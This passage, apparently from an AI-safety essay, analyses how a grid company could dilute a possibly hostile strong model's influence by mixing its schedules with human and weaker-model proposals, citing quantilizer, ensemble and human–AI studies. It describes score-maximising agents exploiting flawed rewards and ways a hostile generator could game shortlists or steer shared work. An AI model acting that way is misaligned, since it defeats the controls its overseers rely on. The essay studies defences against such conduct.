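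As long as nothing triggers the switch, though, the strong model makes every choice, so its influence share is close to 1 in normal operation. A dependence on the remote supplier would never count against the budget, because it adds no hours of power cuts. Unlike a fallback, which protects against harms that the company measures, dilution also reduces the chance of some harms that it doesn't measure.

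The Simplex rule suggests a useful clause for the specification, requiring that the company be able to return to its conservative schedule at any point in the year. Installing the supplier's control units in forty substations would violate this clause if the old schedule needs engineers who can repair the units themselves. The clause would rule out this dependence on the supplier without mentioning suppliers, provided the world model records who can repair what.

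## Proposals written by humans

The grid company's engineers know things that nobody has put in the world model or the specification. They may know that only two people can repair a certain type of transformer, or that the remote supplier took three days to answer a call last winter. An engineer's schedule can reflect this knowledge even if the engineer never thinks to turn it into a rule.

People are also accountable for what they propose. If an engineer's schedule creates a dangerous dependence, the company can ask why, look for payments from the supplier, and dismiss or sue the engineer. The threat of these consequences deters some deliberate harm. An AI model faces no comparable penalty, although its developer might.

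People may also make different mistakes from AI models, and the best evidence on this comes from medicine.

### Do people and models fail on the same cases?

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses to an online platform, and each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

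Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but less often in those where the models failed, because some cases are hard for everyone. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's failures and a model's, slightly below the 0.34 to 0.53 that other studies found between model families. Those studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But in this study too, models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

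Groups that mixed people and models did best. The five models together beat 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician improved every model's results. Zöller and colleagues combined the lists by a weighted vote, so a company that draws one schedule at random wouldn't get the same gain. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses.

### Quantilizers built on human play

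A quantilizer draws from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so it is only as safe as that distribution. Carey used recordings of people playing three games as the base distribution. In each game, he gave the AI a score that differed from what the designer wanted.

| Game | Recordings | What the score rewarded | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
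| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Moving forward without falling over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared the resulting quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with an agent trained to maximise the score.

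The maximisers exploited the flaw every time. The pinball agent, for example, kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers indefinitely. Quantilizers came closer than the maximisers to the designer's goal in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when q was 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory doesn't predict this pattern. Its guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the part missing from the score can only be a penalty. But the theory also assumes that the base distribution is known exactly, while Carey had a limited number of recordings and networks that copied them imperfectly. The best 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games to learn from. The grid company would have the same difficulty if it had kept 20 annual schedules, because the best 10% would be two schedules.

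### Why the human examples must be adequate

The quantilizer's guarantee allows a hidden loss of up to k/q, where k is the average hidden loss in the human examples, so it offers little protection if people often cause such losses.

Suppose one in 100 of the engineers' schedules causes a hidden loss of £10 million, so the average loss from copying the engineers, k, is £100,000. If all the harmful schedules are among the cheapest tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer loses £1 million on average. The quantilizer therefore has a better guarantee than copying the engineers only if the cheapest tenth saves over £900,000 more than their average schedule.

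Hidden benefits can make k misleading. Suppose another one in 100 schedules trains enough staff to prevent £10 million of future damage, which the score doesn't count either. The average hidden effect is now zero, so the engineers' schedules look harmless. But if the training makes those schedules expensive, the cheapest tenth includes all of the harmful schedules and none of the beneficial ones, so the quantilizer still loses £1 million on average.

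Carey proves that if no schedule has a hidden benefit above c, this effect adds at most c(1 − q)/q to the possible loss. Without such a limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. The company can avoid the problem by counting only harms when it estimates k, so that benefits never cancel them out.

### Engineers who use AI

A schedule submitted by an engineer can include choices made by a model. Suppose the strong model has a weight of 20% and the engineers have 40%. If the engineers follow the strong model's advice on suppliers in half of their schedules, the strong model's choice of supplier is used 40% of the time.

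Medical trials suggest that advice of this kind is hard to resist. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model cut physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of AI training. Clinicians can also influence models. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first.

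The order of work therefore matters. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they corrected 35% to 47% of their errors but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The grid company could ask engineers to submit a first draft before consulting any model. That draft would count as a human proposal, and a version revised with AI help would count partly towards the model's share.

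People usually do better with AI help than alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

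Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

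These findings are consistent with the success of mixed groups in diagnosis. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Zöller and colleagues instead collected separate answers and combined them with a formula, so nobody could defer to anybody else.

Combinations of people and AI also did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The engineers could choose the suppliers and repair crews, which are the choices most likely to create a dependence, and let a model fill in the dates. The model could still exploit a gap that involves only dates.

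The company could check whether its engineers' errors are still independent of the model's by using a test that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals. Each person records an answer before seeing the model's, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases if their errors were independent. A rate of 1.5%, about twice that, would suggest that they are not.

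The test needs a lot of data. At those error rates, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000. A company that writes one schedule a year could run it only on smaller, more frequent decisions, such as which transformer to inspect next.

### Variety among people and among models

Unaided people also appear to offer a wider range of ideas than models do. The studies that found similar open-ended answers across models had no reliable human answers for comparison, so Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. They then measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, where 0 means identical.

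| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for everyday objects | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chains of associated words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's, so the difference appears only in comparisons of many answers. Asking the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised their distance on the first test to 0.576, still well below the human figure. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompts can make single ideas more novel, but that different providers' models still produce similar ideas.

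Wenger and Kenett recruited their participants online, so some may have used AI. They removed 12 of the original 114 as suspected bots and compared the rest with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots became common. The two groups were about equally varied.

Newer models may be even more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the object-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on a broader set of everyday requests. Longer answers could explain part of the decline, since Wenger and Kenett found that models looked more alike when a prompt led them to write more. Patel and colleagues had no human group, so their study doesn't show whether people's answers have converged too.

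Variety makes it less likely that most of the pool has the same flaw, which is when a random draw protects the company least, but it doesn't make any particular schedule safe. People who take ideas from AI provide less of this variety. Wenger and Kenett cite an experiment in which writers who used GPT-4 produced stories that were more creative than those of unaided writers, but also more alike.

### Models that imitate people

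The company could save its engineers' time by having a model imitate them. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model trained on human text how a good person would accomplish the task. The model's answers would serve as the base distribution, and the quantilizer would sample many of them and return one of the best.

The essay casts doubt on this method. A single sample is only as capable as the person the model imitates, who may also be less good than he thinks. Asking for more capable people, or selecting harder among the samples, gives better plans but moves further from ordinary human behaviour. With enough selection, the winning answer might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant engineer. The method also takes a lot of compute, because picking the best of 1,000 samples adds only about 10 bits of selection.

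One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise a score directly, not safer than the model they sample from. He thought unsafe training data was a greater danger. Another commenter objected that the guarantee fails if a single action can do unlimited hidden harm. Carey's theorem only requires the average harm to be limited, but that average is very hard to estimate when rare disasters make up most of it.

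The first reply is right about the purpose of quantilizers, but a model can stand in for people only if its proposals are distributed like theirs. Studies of research ideas suggest that current models fall well short. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers. For each paper, they gave nine models a few of the earlier works that probably inspired it and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers.

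Even the closest model would have to move about 35% of its ideas to other categories of motivation to match the human pattern. A difference that large can defeat the guarantee. If one in 1,000 human schedules is harmful, a model that far from the human distribution could write harmful ones up to about 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues prompted the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged ideas that connected the papers. The models were also general assistants, not trained to imitate researchers.

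*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether models propose the research that people go on to publish. Six models wrote over 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026, and the study compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approach, and using up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Several of the models were small and inexpensive, so the strongest models might do better.

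An imitator at the grid company could therefore focus on the same ageing transformers as the engineers and still plan the repairs quite differently. It could also inherit a preference for the remote supplier from its base model. A model trained from scratch on schedules that the engineers wrote before they used AI would be more independent, but the company may have too few of those schedules. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, the company should count an imitator as another AI model when it sets the weights.

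### Slow, costly and sometimes worse

Human proposals cost far more than a model's. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid each of 49 researchers $300 to write one idea within ten days. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which about 5%, or around 200, were distinct. In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts judged the AI's ideas more novel than the people's. As *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, the study compared ideas selected from many AI attempts with the single idea that each person submitted.

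The AI's advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI one. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
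|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all these measures. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' lead afterwards wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. Still, a threshold based on the first reviews would have favoured AI ideas for an advantage that didn't last. The grid company can simulate a schedule more reliably than reviewers can predict how research will turn out, but it should check whether its forecasts also overrate the strong model's schedules.

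This was a 2024 model, and today's models are much better than people at many tasks. If scheduling is one of them, human schedules would rarely pass a demanding quality threshold. At a capability gap of two standard deviations, the weak model needed about 44 attempts per passing schedule. At ten days per schedule, 44 attempts would take the engineers 440 days, so people can't make up for low quality with more attempts.

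As with the weak model, the company could instead rank the engineers' schedules only against each other. It could also ask the engineers to make only the few decisions where they know something the specification leaves out.

People can be hostile or careless too. The supplier could bribe an engineer, or a tired engineer could copy last year's mistake. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. Zöller and colleagues had to exclude platform users who submitted random characters or profanities as diagnoses. The company therefore needs to verify human schedules as strictly as any others and divide the human weight among several people. If four engineers share a weight of 40% equally, bribing one gives the supplier a 10% chance of having its schedule selected.

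## What mixing generators costs and gains in usefulness

When the grid company gives weight to its engineers or its weak model, it takes that weight from the strong model, which probably writes the best schedules. *Usefulness*, the expected quality of the schedule that the selection rule picks, measures any resulting loss in quality. *Coverage* is the chance that the pool contains at least one good schedule. Adding schedules to the pool can't reduce coverage, but it can easily reduce usefulness. If the strong model writes one excellent schedule and nine other generators each write a mediocre one, coverage is 100%, but a uniform draw picks the excellent schedule only one time in ten.

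### The price of a cap

Suppose source-first selection limits the strong model to an influence share of c. Let μ be the average quality of its schedules and Δ the capability gap, so that the other generators' schedules average μ − Δ. Then

expected quality = cμ + (1 − c)(μ − Δ) = μ − (1 − c)Δ.

Capping the strong model's share at c lowers usefulness by (1 − c)Δ compared with using it every time. If the gap Δ is 2 standard deviations, the loss is 1.8 standard deviations with a cap of 10%, 1.0 with a cap of 50% and 0.2 with a cap of 90%. If one standard deviation is worth £1 million a year to the company, the 10% cap costs £1.8 million a year.

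A quality threshold reduces how much quality the cap sacrifices, but it adds work. With the threshold at the strong model's average, the two models' passing schedules are so similar in quality that limiting the strong model to a 10% share lowers average quality by only about 0.4 standard deviations. However, the weak model needs about 44 attempts for each schedule that passes.

The company could instead draw from the best tenth of each generator's list. If quality follows a bell curve, the best tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the generator's own mean. With the strong model's share capped at 10% and a gap of 2 standard deviations between it and the other generators, the selected schedule would be about as good on average as a random one from the strong model. The cap still lowers average quality by 1.8 standard deviations compared with drawing only from the strong model's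 best tenth. Selecting this heavily can also make accidental harm up to ten times as likely.

The formula uses only the average gap. The strong model may be far better at planning after a storm and the engineers better at planning for old transformers, but fixed weights treat both tasks alike. The company would get better schedules by sending each task to whoever does it best, but then the strong model would control every task it does best.

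### When a partial cap makes sense

Suppose the company thinks the strong model is hostile with probability p, and that picking one hostile schedule would do harm H, measured on the same scale as quality. If the other generators are harmless, giving the strong model a share of c adds cΔ to expected quality and subtracts cpH. Both amounts are proportional to c, so no share between 0 and 1 is better than both 0 and 1. The company should always use the strong model if Δ is larger than pH, and never use it if Δ is smaller.

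A partial cap can be best when harm requires several picks. If the remote supplier gains power only by winning three particular decisions, the expected harm is pHc³, while the quality gained over those decisions is 3cΔ. The difference between them is greatest at

c = √(Δ/(pH)),

or at c = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If pH is 25 times as large as Δ, the best share is 20%. A partial cap can also make sense if the company has a fixed limit on the risk it will accept, or if it expects to catch a hostile model soon after its first win.

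### Sampling the best model again

The formula assumes that the company picks one schedule and uses it unchanged. In layered systems like those Wolf and colleagues attacked, an aggregator instead combines several models' answers into one. Variety is more likely to help in this design, called *mixture of agents*, because the aggregator can leave out poor answers.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit of mixing comes from using different models or just from having more answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers with reference answers, an aggregator combining answers from six open models won 59.1% of comparisons. The same aggregator won 65.7% when it combined six answers from the best of those models. Alone, the best model won 53.1% and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%. Mixing models therefore beat a single answer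 from the best one, but combining several answers from that model worked better.

In a second test, they used three models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the specialist beat the best of the 13 mixtures by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Choosing the specialist requires knowing which model is best for each question. Averaged across the three subjects, the best all-round model scored 59.7% when sampled alone, while the two best mixtures scored 59.9% and 60.0%.

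Li and colleagues also found that the final score was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in the proposals' average quality, and 1.4 to 2.8 points higher for each standard deviation increase in their diversity. With 30 answers from one model already combined, adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5 points. For the grid company, the loss from a weak generator would probably be larger, because a random draw doesn't filter out poor schedules.

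*Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reached a different conclusion with a system in which models vote over several rounds. The same procedure did worse when run on only the best member, so the gains came from using different models and not just from the extra computation. The voting method also affected accuracy. On a mathematics competition, accuracy in the best round was 82.5% when each model had a limited voting budget and strong support used up more of it, and 78.3% without the budget.

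Variety can also come from a single model. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 different combinations of prompts and tools, such as web search and running code. These 15 agents read one another's answers, revised their own and then voted. They scored 32.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeatedly sampling the best agent scored 29.3% with a similar amount of computation, and a single answer scored 21.6%. Using more than about 12 agents helped little.

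This kind of variety makes the system more useful without reducing any generator's influence. Gemini wrote every answer, so its share of the influence was still 100%. The grid company could use the same method to get better schedules from each of its proposal generators, but it would still need other generators in case the strong model is hostile.

### What a group knows and what it can find

In TUMIX, at least one agent found the right answer to 65% or more of the questions, but the system's final answers were right only about 34% of the time, even with extra computation. The agents threw away some of the correct answers as they revised their work.

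Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar gap on 305 legal questions with four options each. The first row of the table shows the average score of the 15 models they tested, which is what a company would get on average by picking one of them at random for each question.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One of the 15 models, drawn at random | 74.6% |
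| Vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model alone | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 is right | 98.4% |

The random draw scores 16 points below the best model. This matches the formula for the expected loss when the best model is drawn one time in 15 and scores 17 points above the rest. Voting recovers a little over half of the loss. It can't recover more because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

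The 98.4% figure doesn't prove that some model knew the answer to nearly every question, because 15 people guessing independently would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 0.987). Guessing would contribute much less on questions with free-form answers, where no model averaged above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

High coverage is valuable when something can recognise a good answer. A program that could look up the relevant law and reject every wrong option would turn 98.4% coverage into 98.4% accuracy, even if some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Without such a program, high coverage doesn't help the company choose which answer to use.

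The same is true of schedules. Suppose 60% of honest schedules depend on the remote supplier and 40% avoid it. A pool of ten independent schedules then has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one that avoids it. If the specification has a clause about suppliers, the verifier removes the schedules that depend on the remote one, and the company gets a safe schedule whenever the pool contains one. Without that clause, all ten pass, and a random draw avoids the supplier only 40% of the time. Adding another 90 schedules would make the pool even more likely to contain a safe one but would not change the 40%.

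A larger pool is also more likely to contain a harmful schedule. If one schedule in 1,000 exploits a gap in the specification, a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A uniform draw would still pick such a schedule only 0.1% of the time, but a rule that picks the highest-scoring schedule would choose it whenever exploiting the gap gives it the top score.

### Proofs and program repairs

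Formal verification of software is close to the grid company's design, because a trusted program decides whether each candidate passes. In one kind of test, models have to add enough missing proof hints to a program for the Dafny programming language's verifier to accept it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best model solved about 89% of the tasks, and about 96% were solved by at least one model. The other models therefore solved nearly two thirds of the tasks that the best one missed.

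Some of that gain may come from extra attempts. The wider study, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), allowed each model five attempts on most tasks, so the group had several times as many attempts as its best member. The best single-model result on these tasks rose from 68% to 89% in a year. The paper's summary describes the rise as 68% to 96%, but the second figure is for a group of models.

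Bursuc and colleagues also translated specifications between languages and inspected a sample by hand. A handful had trivial solutions that met the specification without doing what its author intended. For such specifications, extra generators raise the chance that some program passes, but also the chance that a useless program passes.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, studied cases where there isn't time to check every candidate. Ten models from five families each wrote ten repairs for each of 525 bugs in real Java programs. A bug counted as fixed if at least one repair sent for testing passed all the tests.

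| Repairs sent for testing | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Ten from the best model | 112 |
| One from each of the ten models | 97 |
| The ten most like the rest of the pool | 25 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 164 |
| All 100 | 205 |

An even mixture did worse than the best model because nine of the ten repairs tested came from weaker models. Choosing the most typical repairs worked very badly, since the models often wrote similar wrong ones. Choosing repairs that differed from one another worked much better, fixing 152 to 167 bugs depending on how the researchers measured difference. This method had 100 repairs to choose from, and the study doesn't compare it with taking 100 from the best model.

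On the same bugs, an even mixture of two models' repairs did worse than the better model alone for 17 of the 45 possible pairs. Compared with the better model, the mixtures ranged from 15 fewer bugs fixed to 22 more. When the researchers chose repairs for how they differed from each other, every pair beat its better model.

The grid company could use this method to decide which schedules to put through an expensive simulation. But the method would give a hostile generator a new way to gain influence. The generator could take most of the places on the shortlist by writing schedules that look unusual but share one hidden flaw. The company should therefore fix how many places each generator gets, then choose varied schedules from each generator's list.

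### Searching with several models at once

Generators can also improve one another's work. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method, developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI, that repeatedly chooses between asking for a new solution and refining an old one. The method uses the results so far to estimate a range of likely scores for each option, draws a random score from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. It usually picks options that have done well, but sometimes tries uncertain ones.

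Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* extends this to several models, using a method that also chooses which model to ask. The test used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Each method could make up to 250 model calls per puzzle.

| Method | Puzzles with a correct solution |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, sampled repeatedly | 23% |
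| o4-mini with tree search | 27.5% |
| Three models with tree search | Over 30% |
| Three models, only two final answers allowed | 19.2% |

The better search method helped more than the extra models, which raised the number of puzzles solved by only a few. But the models together solved some puzzles that none of them solved alone. In one case, o4-mini wrote a wrong solution, and the other two models used it as a hint to find the right one.

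The last row also shows high coverage that the system couldn't fully use. The search scored each solution by how many of the puzzle's examples it solved, but a program can solve the examples and still have the wrong rule. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reliable way to score solutions, which can be hard to build.

The method has two serious drawbacks for dilution. It shifts calls towards whichever model scores best on the problem, so a strong generator can end up with nearly all the influence. The models also read each other's attempts, so a hostile one can affect solutions it didn't write.

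Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announces a commercial system that goes further by training a language model to decide which other models to call and how to combine their work. The company says the system outperforms leading models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 in several applications. It also says that using many models lets customers keep working if one provider withdraws access. A grid company would value that reliability, but the coordinating model would influence every schedule, so it would need at least as much scrutiny as the strong model.

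### Do varied groups discover more?

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a more general case for variety in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They expect breakthroughs to come from varied groups of AI agents instead of a single superintelligent one, for much the same reasons that science advances through communities. Varied groups search more widely, let some members take risks while others stay cautious, and keep unpopular ideas alive. For decades, for example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few people kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right.

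Part of the argument rests on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem solver improves a solution until its own method finds nothing better, and then another solver continues. Suppose one generator improves schedules only by moving dates and another only by swapping repair crews. The first gets stuck when no date can move. The second then swaps two crews, which frees a week, so the first can improve the schedule again. Two copies of the first generator would have stayed stuck, even if that generator was better than the second on its own.

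The argument holds only if the problem is hard enough that good solvers get stuck, different solvers get stuck in different places, and they can build on each other's work. Singer and Garzino Demo add that asking one model to play several roles isn't enough, because all the roles share its blind spots. They also recommend using models with different training data and architectures.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. It assumes that, for every imperfect solution, some available solver can improve it, while the "best" group ends up as copies of one solver. A group in which some solver can always make progress will naturally beat copies of a solver that sometimes can't. Variety may still be useful, but her objection means that the grid company can't use the theorem to determine whether its own generators complement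 each other in this way.

The evidence on AI models is mixed. Models from different families often fail on the same problems, with failure correlations of 0.34 to 0.53 between families. Li and colleagues compared mixtures with repeated samples from the best model and found that the quality of the members usually mattered more than their variety. But the proof and repair experiments found many problems that only a few models could solve, as the argument predicts for hard tasks.

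Letting generators build on each other's work conflicts with dilution, because the company wants each generator to finish its schedule before seeing anyone else's. One compromise is to let the engineers and the weak model improve each other's drafts while the strong model works alone. The strong model then can't improve the others' schedules, and the engineers and the weak model become less independent of each other.

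### Money, delay and checking

Singer and Garzino Demo expect the computing needs of varied AI groups to be manageable and often negligible. That depends on how the group works: TUMIX and similar methods used roughly 100 times as many tokens as a single answer. Chen and colleagues cut the number of model calls by about half, with almost no loss of accuracy, by letting a model decide when further revision was pointless.

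Picking one model at random can take much less compute than combining the outputs of several. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, studied systems that average several models' probabilities for the next token and sample from the average. The usual method runs every model for every token. Sampling from one model, picked at random with probability equal to its weight in the average, gives each token exactly the same probability as the usual method does. Only one model has to run at each step, which made their system 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast.

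The grid company can do the same with whole schedules by picking the generator at random before anybody starts work. Suppose a schedule costs £200 from the strong model, £5 from the weak model and £20,000 from the engineers, and the weights are 20%, 40% and 40%. Asking all three costs £20,205 per decision. Picking one first costs £8,042 on average, and the company waits ten days for the engineers only when it picks them. It should pick once per schedule, not once per token, because a strong model that wrote 20% of the tokens would help to write nearly every schedule.

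But if the company draws first, it can't compare schedules to find gaps in the specification, and it has no other candidates if the chosen generator fails. Receiving a request would also reveal to a hostile model that its schedule could be used. The company could hide this by sometimes requesting schedules it doesn't intend to use, which would require a few extra model runs.

If all the generators write schedules, they can work at the same time, so the wait is only as long as the slowest one takes. Methods that combine models token by token save much less time by running them in parallel. Fu and colleagues found that running the models on separate devices was only slightly faster than running them in turn, because the devices had to exchange data after every token.

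Each extra schedule also needs checking. The work of verifying schedules grows in proportion to their number, but the work of comparing every schedule with every other grows with the square of their number. Twenty schedules make 190 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. A computer can compare the text of that many pairs quickly. But an engineer who needs one minute to judge whether two schedules differ in a way that matters would take about three hours to compare 20 schedules and more than 8,000 hours to compare 1,000.
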